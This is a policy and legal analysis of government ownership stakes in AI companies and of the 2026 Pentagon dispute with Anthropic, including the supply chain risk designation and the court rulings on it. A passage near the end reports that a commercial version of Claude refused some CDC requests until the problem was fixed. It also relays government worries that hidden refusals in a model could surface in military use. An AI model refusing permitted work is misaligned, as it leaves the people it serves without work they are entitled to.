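PublicSource reports that Trump or someone he names has these powers while he is president, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In a November 2025 letter to the company, Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the government's seat on the board (Trump, 2025). The agreement calls this director independent, but although Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, he works for the government.

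The government had already threatened to use its veto over US Steel. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped it.

Golden shares are rare in the United States. Holland & Knight (2025) notes that other governments have typically created them when privatising strategic companies, as Britain did with the defence company BAE Systems. European law limits the powers these shares can carry. In 2002 the European Court of Justice rejected a French golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because it gave officials too much discretion. On the same day the court accepted Belgian golden shares in two energy companies because the minister had to meet a deadline,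 give reasons and accept court review. An AI developer that could not avoid a golden share could ask for the same terms.

### A share of revenue from chip exports

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their H20 and MI308 AI chips to China. In August the companies agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales in return for export licences. Trump had first asked Nvidia for 20%, according to Fortune (2025). The agreement gave the government money but no votes, board seat or veto. Wealth Professional's *Trump secures 15% revenue share from Nvidia, AMD* cites an estimate that the government would receive about $5 billion a year from sales of $35 billion.

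Officials called the payments voluntary so that they would not count as a tax. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Even if the policy is legal, it is hard to justify, because a payment does not reduce any threat the chips pose to national security, and companies should not need to pay to export chips that pose no threat. Fortune (2025) argued that the deal turned export controls into something like a bargaining tool.

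It is unclear how much the government collected. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payments, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. The next month, the US government imposed a 25% tariff on such chips entering the United States on their way to other countries.

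A government could make the same demand of a model developer. If a little over a third of Anthropic's revenue still came from abroad in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in 2025, a 15% charge on foreign sales would have cost the company about $900 million that quarter. Unlike a golden share, the charge would leave the company's governance structure unchanged, but it would give the government a financial reason to require licences.

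### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Sam Altman proposed that every leading American developer give the same percentage to a public fund. The fund would follow the model of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

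Altman had first suggested a government stake in early 2025, long before OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But the report of the offer came six days after that delay, which made the offer look like an attempt to win favour. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal seemed more like a "political move" than a way to benefit the public (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*).

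News reports did not mention voting terms, which would determine whether the stake gave the government any control. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. The CHIPS Act gave officials a legal basis for the Intel deal, but there is no similar law for AI developers. American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical analysis from a centre-right think tank, argues that Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to invest and spend the money.

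In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the Trump administration. Around the start of October, Trump told TIME that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Neither company had announced an agreement by early December.

### The Sanders bill

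U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill published in June 2026, goes much further. It would make each large AI company issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, including those that run data centres or make chips or advanced robots. Companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days, so Google DeepMind would have to leave Alphabet.

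Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for serious failings. The directors chosen by the commissioners could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. The commissioners would have to publish their votes every quarter.

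Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It has not become law, and Sanders and the sponsors of the other AI bills would have to reintroduce their bills in January. Trump likes the idea of public stakes but has not endorsed Sanders's bill, which he could veto.

### A hypothetical stake in Anthropic

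If the US government acquired shares in Anthropic under the company's current share classes, the founders' share, which has 50.1% of the vote on general matters, would limit the government's voting power. A government with 5% of the Class A votes would have about 2.5% of the total vote (0.05 × 49.9%), and one with half of them would have about 25%. Neither stake would help it elect the four directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the founders could outvote it on the other three.

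| Hypothetical holding | Share of general votes | Power over directors | Power over a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Class A | About 2.5% | None alone | None |
| 50% of Class A | About 25% | None alone | None |
| 50% of every class | 50% | Could probably elect three and block the Trust's choice of four | Indirect, through the board |
| Golden share with a veto over releases | None | None, unless the share includes a seat | Can stop any release |

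The third row applies the Sanders bill literally. The government would get half of each class, so Anthropic would have to issue it a second Class F share and a second Class T share. Assuming each class kept its present total votes, the government would have half of the general votes, with 25.05% from Class F and 24.95% from Class A. It would win most general votes, because some other stockholders would not vote. The government and the Trust would each have half of the Class T votes, so neither could replace the Trust's directors without the other.

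A golden share with a veto over releases would let the government block a release that the founders, the Trust and the board had approved, but not force Anthropic to release a model or accept a military use. The US Steel share also restricts plant closures, and the equivalent for an AI company would be a veto over withdrawing a model. Anthropic might then have to keep supplying a model that its staff considered dangerous. A board should resist this second veto more firmly than the first, because it could stop the company from following its safety framework.

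Even the 5% stake would be large enough for the government to sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit and the public benefit. The government would also gain votes if the founders lost control. Once Anthropic had cancelled the Class F share, a government with half of Class A would have half of the general votes.

Persuading Anthropic's founders would be more effective for a government than buying shares. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that four of the seven founders are enough to decide the Class F vote. A government that won over four of them would have more general votes on its side than if it owned every Class A share.

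### The same stakes at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a state with 5% or even 50% of the ordinary shares could not elect any directors, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints them all through its Class N shares. The main cost to the Foundation would be financial. If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, the Foundation's stake, which was 26% at the time of the restructuring, would fall to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion at the $852 billion valuation. California's attorney general might ask why a charity meant to benefit all of humanity should give that much to one country's government.

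Under the Sanders bill, the government would also receive half of the Class N votes, and it and the Foundation would have to agree on every new director. The bill also bars AI companies from sharing directors with organisations that are not AI companies. If the Foundation did not count as an AI company, nine of its 11 directors would have to leave either its board or the company's. This would end the overlap that weakens the Foundation's oversight, but the Foundation would also have to share control of the company with the government.

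A golden share that let the government veto model releases would leave the Safety and Security Committee's power intact, because either the committee or the government could block a release. The Foundation would probably need to agree to the new share, unless Congress imposed it. If the share also let the government block the withdrawal of models, the committee could no longer halt a model already in use without the government's permission.

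### When the regulator profits from the company

The Commerce Department, which owns the Intel shares, restricted Anthropic's models in June and would house the AI regulator under all three main bills in Congress. If it also held 5% of OpenAI, a safety decision that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion. Restricting one of OpenAI's competitors might earn the government money. Officials might ignore both effects, but a company they ruled against would have reason to suspect that the stake had influenced them.

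Altman's plan to give the government a stake in every leading developer would reduce its temptation to favour one of them. But the government would still profit from lenient safety rules and from keeping out new competitors. American Action Forum adds that directors who represent the same owner at rival companies might manage the whole industry together and weaken competition.

The federal government already takes 21% of AI companies' taxable profits through corporate tax, so supporters of public stakes can argue that another 5% would be a modest addition. But tax revenue comes from every profitable company and arrives long after a government decision, whereas a share price can fall the same day. Officials who have boasted about a successful investment may also hesitate to cause a loss.

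Evidence from environmental law suggests that the conflict is real. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and those that did were about 20% less likely to be fined. The owners were often local governments, so the regulators usually did not profit from the facilities. The study shows that regulators find it hard to punish other parts of government, and a regulator that owned the company could be even more reluctant.

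The argument for public ownership is partly about fairness. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from the work of millions of people, who should share in the profits. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Sanders also wants the public to have the power to stop harmful developments, which a tax would not provide. Voters could hold elected officials responsible for how the government used its shares, but they have no such influence over Anthropic's founders or OpenAI's directors.

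The Sanders bill may not achieve either aim. The fund could not sell its shares, so a 5% payment from $7 trillion would require $350 billion a year in dividends. Because the government would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total. Many of them make no profit. The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors' conduct. That might rule out a joint slowdown of AI development, which is one of the main things a cautious public owner would want.

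A government can share in an industry's gains without owning the companies it regulates. Alaska put oil income into a diversified fund instead of taking control of oil companies, and Norway's fund invests only abroad. Amodei has suggested paying for income support through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. A tax would leave existing boards in control and give officials less reason to protect a particular company's share price. If Congress prefers shares, a separate fund could hold them without voting rights, and Congress could keep the fund's managers apart from the safety regulator.

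### Evidence on golden shares and state minority stakes

Governments often keep influence over companies long after selling them. *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (Bernardo Bortolotti and Mara Faccio, 2009) found that at the end of 2000, governments still controlled 62.4% of the privatised companies it studied in wealthy countries, either as the largest owner or through a golden share. An AI developer that accepts a temporary state stake should therefore insist on an end date.

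Minority stakes can help companies that lack money. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (2013), by Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio, followed more than 300 listed Brazilian companies from 1995 to 2009. Companies became more profitable after the state development bank bought shares, and those short of capital invested more. The benefits shrank as Brazil's financial institutions developed. Anthropic has large cash reserves, so it would probably gain much less.

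Brazil also shows how a state can use a stake to change management. The development bank and the pension funds of state-owned companies held a large part of Vale, a mining company that the government had privatised in 1997. The government wanted Vale to build more steel mills in Brazil and criticised it for dismissing workers. In 2011 these shareholders replaced the chief executive, Roger Agnelli, although Vale had been highly profitable under him.

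China uses much smaller stakes, called special management shares, which bring the state little money but give it a direct role in decisions it cares about. In 2021 a state-backed company paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, for 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds important Chinese licences, and appointed one of its three directors. A state investor took 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo on similar terms. According to Weibo's annual reports, the state's director can veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

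The effect of these shares is difficult to isolate because Chinese law already required online platforms to censor content. *Investing with the Government* (2024), a field experiment by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, offers better evidence of what companies expect from state investors. The researchers asked Chinese investment firms to rate profiles of possible investors with randomly varied characteristics. The firms had a reason to answer honestly because their ratings helped determine which real investors they would meet. The firms and investors in the study together managed nearly $1 trillion.

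In an experiment with Chinese firms, private firms generally disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing ones disliked them most. Their main concern was political interference. State-owned firms did not share this dislike. The experiment measured preferences, not what happened after the government invested, and private Chinese firms may expect more interference than American ones would. The results still suggest that a strong AI developer would accept a state shareholder mainly when it needed something else from the state.

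## What happened to Anthropic when the US government withdrew its support

At 3:47 pm on Friday 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models. The order came more than an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for the company to drop its last two limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a measure targeting Anthropic's customers and partners, which put far more of its business at risk. One federal court has since ruled largely for Anthropic in disputes over the government's actions, and another has ruled against it.

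### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth had set the deadline and made his two threats at the meeting on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) includes an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not describe the models as unsafe. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them.

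Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have taken the decision away from Anthropic's board. A supply chain risk designation leaves the board free to refuse but penalizes the company for refusing.

No court has decided whether the Act reaches that far. The government would have had a stronger case for demanding the existing model on new contract terms than for making Anthropic train a different one. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, said the designation appeared to be a step back from using the Act. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Act, but Anthropic later cited the threat in court as evidence that officials did not really consider the company dangerous.

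### Ending a contract, excluding a product and cutting all ties

The president gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 4 March the company received two formal notices, each under a different statute. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

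These measures differ greatly in how much of a company's business they affect.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a contract | The agency that signed it | Ordinary purchasing rules | Open to any agency that acts lawfully |
| Stop all federal use | Every agency | The president's order | The California court ruled against it |
| Exclude Claude from defence work | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The first designation has fallen; the second stands |
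| Make contractors cut all ties | Every company that does business with the military | None, as the government conceded | The California court ruled against it |

For example, an exclusion from defence work stops Amazon from using Claude to carry out a Pentagon contract, but Amazon can still sell Claude to a bank. Hegseth's order would have made Amazon choose between Anthropic and the US military. Amazon and Google accounted for almost half of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so the order threatened much more revenue than the Pentagon's own purchases brought in.

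Hegseth's order could have worked even without a legal basis. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could have stopped giving work to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. Mortlock and colleagues warned their clients of this kind of informal enforcement. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported the order but would not agree to an injunction against it.

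### The two statutes

Congress passed what became section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, but only to guard against the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The secretary must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives the department considered.

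Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply chain risk covers "any person", not only an adversary, and ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "otherwise subvert". The outcome of the litigation depended largely on those words.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company that receives a notice under section 4713 can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the other measures in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

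The government had rarely, if ever, treated an American company this way. Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* compares the designation with measures that other US agencies had taken, under other laws, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Anthropic, by contrast, had a top secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's own security agency had granted after 18 months of vetting.

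### The first rulings, in March and April

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the announcements. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and switch to another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case, but they agreed to hear it quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtained vital AI technology while the United States was at war with Iran.

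From April, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for their non-defence work, but the Pentagon could still exclude it from defence work. The broad threat to the company's partners had lasted less than four weeks.

In March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the contract talks, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. By the hearing on 19 May, the government had changed its main argument. The Pentagon now said its "true concern" was that the company might hide restrictions in a future model before delivery, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon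 Swingle, on a "very real prospect of new red lines".

Anthropic had also asked the Pentagon to reconsider the designation. The department refused in early June, the legal news service MLex reported.

### The California judgment of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She concluded that the company's public statements about surveillance and autonomous weapons were protected speech and had been a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

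The government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements. It argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years while giving the company high security approvals and consistent praise. She also noted that officials were still negotiating. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memo, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here."

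The designation failed on other grounds too. Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and Lin found no reason to expect it from a company that had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Anthropic also had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted on them, although it could have corrected the mistake about its access to Claude in one reply.

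Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also ruled for several agencies that had taken no part or had only suspended Claude temporarily.

The free speech part of the judgment protects a company that criticises the government in public. It would give less protection to a company that refused the same terms quietly, because there would be no speech for officials to punish. Such a company would need the arguments about sabotage and fair procedure, and a judge applying a broader statute might reject the sabotage argument, as happened to Anthropic a month later.

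### The D.C. Circuit's judgment of 25 September

The appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it shapes what the product will do for the military. According to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

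The majority also accepted that the Pentagon had no less severe option that would have worked. Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could have solved the problem by ending the company's contracts, without labelling it a threat. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court answered that ending the contracts while stating the same concerns would have damaged the company's reputation just as much. Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

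Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. The phrase comes at the end of a list, and a general phrase in that position usually takes its meaning from the items before it, which here were sabotage and malicious interference. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

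National Law Review gives two examples of how far the majority's reading could extend. A software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" its product. Most business software has both features, so officials would have wide discretion over whom to designate.

### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the difference between the two decisions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which requires bad intent. Both decisions can therefore stand, and the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the newer law even though its designation under the older one was illegal.

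But the courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Lin inferred from the continuing negotiations that officials wanted to punish Anthropic publicly and did not believe it was dangerous. The appeals judges reasoned that the Pentagon had been willing to do business with Anthropic after years of its safety advocacy, so the contract dispute, rather than the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

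The courts may have disagreed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin considered the exclusion from defence work together with a government-wide ban and an order to private companies to abandon Anthropic. The ban and the order look like punishment because they go far beyond what the military needed to protect its own systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion, which is closer to a customer's ordinary choice of supplier.

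The courts also disagreed about when the government should hear Anthropic's side. Lin thought it should do so before acting unless there was a real emergency, and relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company on a Pentagon blacklist. The September panel thought a hearing afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act fast. The timing matters a great deal to a company because customers may leave before a later hearing.

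### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's rules on notice and response. It also said that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on fair procedure and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

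The government answered on 18 November that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court, according to Foretek (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the exclusion from defence work remained in force.

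### Can a supplier's safeguards endanger the military?

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic acted in good faith. It resembles Wei and Shu's warning about refusals built into a model, with the further point that testing may not find them. Neither side can fully predict the result of training, so a refusal might appear only in a rare situation that the Pentagon's tests did not include. The military would then have to trust the intentions of a supplier that had openly objected to some lawful uses.

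Some evidence supports this concern. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Michael also told the court that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. If that account is accurate, officials had good reason to find the offer unworkable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

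The argument applies to every developer, though, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded to the California court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before installing it. The two disputed limits were also contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the military's systems.

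Giving in might not have protected the company. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of its contract, and Lin took this as conceding that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have removed the alleged risk. A board deciding whether to give up a safeguard would want to know what it would get in return, which was unclear in this case.

On 20 October, seventeen former national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, filed a brief supporting a rehearing. They warned that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted by MeriTalk. They expected the ruling to discourage developers from setting limits on how customers use their technology.

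The evidence for this prediction is still thin. OpenAI added a limit on domestic surveillance to its Pentagon contract after the government announced Anthropic's designation, so the threat did not stop every developer from asking for limits. But the majority's reasoning creates a troubling incentive. The majority treats restrictions that a developer builds into the model as manipulation, whereas a contract term alone does not change how the product works. A developer that wanted to reduce its legal risk could remove the technical safeguard and keep only the contract term, which is harder to enforce.

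### What agencies kept using

Most agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to it. Within a week the Treasury had removed it and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it. The National Nuclear Security Administration ordered contractors to pause work that used Claude. Few of these agencies had any role in the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

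The government became interested in Anthropic again in April, when the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. At the time, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was telling another court that Anthropic's products were a danger.

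This suggests that a product the government badly wants can protect a company better than a contract. But Mythos did not end the dispute, and in June the Commerce Department restricted a later version because of its abilities.

The Pentagon says it replaced Claude in most of its AI workflows. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Some contracts may therefore have formally remained in force after the work had stopped.

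### The effect on Anthropic's business

In its court filings Anthropic predicted that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It expected the total loss in 2026 to reach "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

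Anthropic's total revenue still grew by almost half between the second and third quarters. Investors valued the company at $380 billion two weeks before the break and at about $2 trillion when it listed in November. The payments company Ramp found that the share of its American business customers paying for Anthropic's products rose from about 24% in February to about 34% in April, when it passed OpenAI's share. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and few are likely to be large defence contractors.

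These figures do not prove that the forecast was exaggerated, because it assumed that all the measures would stay in force, and Lin blocked the broadest ones after 27 days. Lin therefore gave little weight to Anthropic's growth after the injunction. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the company's valuation, which had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time the court ruled.

The exclusion under section 4713 is a better test, because it has applied since March. Anthropic's growth shows that a frontier developer can lose access to defence work and keep growing, at least when private demand is rising this quickly. The company may have lost most of its defence-related revenue, as it predicted, without a visible effect on its total revenue. It has not published how much it lost.

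The exclusion could still spread beyond defence work. Its terms forbid contractors to use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether this covers an accounting program that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a Pentagon project. Some contractors may avoid the question by removing Anthropic's products from the whole company, even though Hegseth had no power to require it.

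### What changed in Anthropic's governance

Several parts of Anthropic's governance changed around the time of the dispute, but the government clearly caused only one of these changes.

| What changed | When | Anthropic's explanation | Did the dispute cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most limits on military use | During the talks, before the break | The Pentagon asked for all lawful uses | Yes |
| The promise to pause alone | 24 February 2026 | Competitors would continue, and governments had been slow to act | Probably not |
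| Two new directors | February and April 2026 | Their experience in business, government and medicine | Possible for the first, unlikely for the second |
| Founders' 50.1% of general votes | With the 2026 listing | Part of the share structure for a public company | Probably not |

**Usage limits.** After the Pentagon began asking Anthropic to allow all lawful uses in September 2025, the company gave up all but two of its restrictions. The government had won most of what it wanted before it withdrew its support. The withdrawal did not win the rest, as Anthropic still defended both remaining limits in its October petition, although the wording it offered in the last drafts of early March is not public.

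On 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. The new version drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

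Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also wrote that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that no single company could meet some of Anthropic's own strictest requirements. CNN quoted a person familiar with the decision who said it was unrelated to the talks with the Pentagon.

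The Pentagon's demands probably did not cause Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, though the timing looks suspicious. Anthropic had been working on the revision for months, and the Pentagon wanted freedom to use existing models, not faster training of new ones. Dropping the promise did not satisfy any of Hegseth's demands. Government policy may have mattered in another way, since Anthropic might have kept a stricter promise if a law had bound its competitors too.

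The change still weakened Anthropic's safety governance. A director who wants to stop a dangerous project can no longer cite a rule that requires stopping it, and has to persuade colleagues that stopping is worth losing ground to competitors. An analyst who looked only at the Pentagon dispute would see Anthropic defending its principles and could miss that its safety governance had weakened.

Chris Liddell, a former Trump official, joined Anthropic's board in February, when the dispute was already in the news. His contacts may have been part of his appeal, though Anthropic emphasised his long experience in technology and government. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave the Trust's appointees a majority of the board. The dispute does not explain that majority, because Anthropic had given the Trust the right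 to it years before.

The founders' special share came with the stock market listing, when outsiders could buy voting shares for the first time. Founders of other technology companies have taken similar shares without any dispute with a government, so the listing is enough to explain it. After February, the founders may also have wanted the share because it protects directors who refuse an official's demand.

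### Pressure from investors and staff

Reuters reported in early March that some of Anthropic's investors were urging the company to calm the dispute. Investors had also contacted the company with concerns about the government's measures, according to its court filings. Pressure from investors may partly explain why Anthropic kept negotiating, but it did not accept the Pentagon's terms. Other investors supported the company publicly. A group that included the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief on its side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

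Little is known about pressure from Anthropic's own employees. On 27 February Amodei sent them a memo in which he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said the government disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. The memo leaked on 4 March, the day Michael wrote that a deal was close, and Amodei apologised for its tone the next day. No deal followed, and the leak may have made one harder to reach, though the department had already signed the designation.

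Employees of competing companies supported Anthropic in court. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities in the D.C. Circuit, and 38 people who worked at major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI. Their employers had signed or were negotiating agreements with the Pentagon at the time.

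## What happened to other companies when state support changed

Anthropic's break with the US government is less than a year old, so its lasting effects are unknown. Comsat, USEC, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are older and have longer records. Congress created each of them by special statute, and the government later changed the support it gave them. South Korea's programme for national AI models, which drops teams at successive reviews, is a current case.

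An ordinary American company files a charter with a state such as Delaware. Congress can also create a company through a law that sets its purpose, privileges and board rules, which Congress can later change. In a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak, the Supreme Court decided that a company created this way must respect constitutional rights as an agency does if the government also keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. At Comsat, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the president appointed only a minority of the directors.

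| Case | What the state gave | What governance came with it | What changed | What was left five to ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat | Sole US access to the Intelsat satellite system | The president appointed 3 of 15 directors | Congress ended its special position in 2000 | No independent company; Intelsat owned the main business |
| USEC | Leases on two uranium plants and the right to buy Russian weapons uranium | The president appointed the whole board until the sale, and the law limited ownership after it | The government sold the company in 1998 | One working plant with old technology, and a request for a federal loan guarantee |
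| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Tax exemptions, Treasury credit and an implied guarantee | The president appointed 5 of 18 directors at each, and officials set housing goals | The government took control in 2008 | Both still under government control and paying it their profits |
| South Korean AI teams | Chips, data and research money | Teams had to train models from scratch and publish them | The government dropped three teams in 2026 | Too early to know |

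### Comsat

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 authorised a profit-making company that would run satellite communications for the United States without being a government agency. Under the text in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, the president appoints the first board with the Senate's consent, and Congress keeps the right to amend or repeal the Act at any time.

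Comsat raised $200 million from its first share sale in 1964. Half the shares went to communications companies such as AT&T, ITT and Western Union, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. These companies elected six directors, the public stockholders elected six and the U.S. president appointed three. AT&T also owned undersea cables, which competed with satellites, so some of Comsat's directors came from a competitor. In 1969 Congress' *Public Law 91-3* tied the communications companies' seats to the size of their holdings and kept the president's three seats, each for a three-year term.

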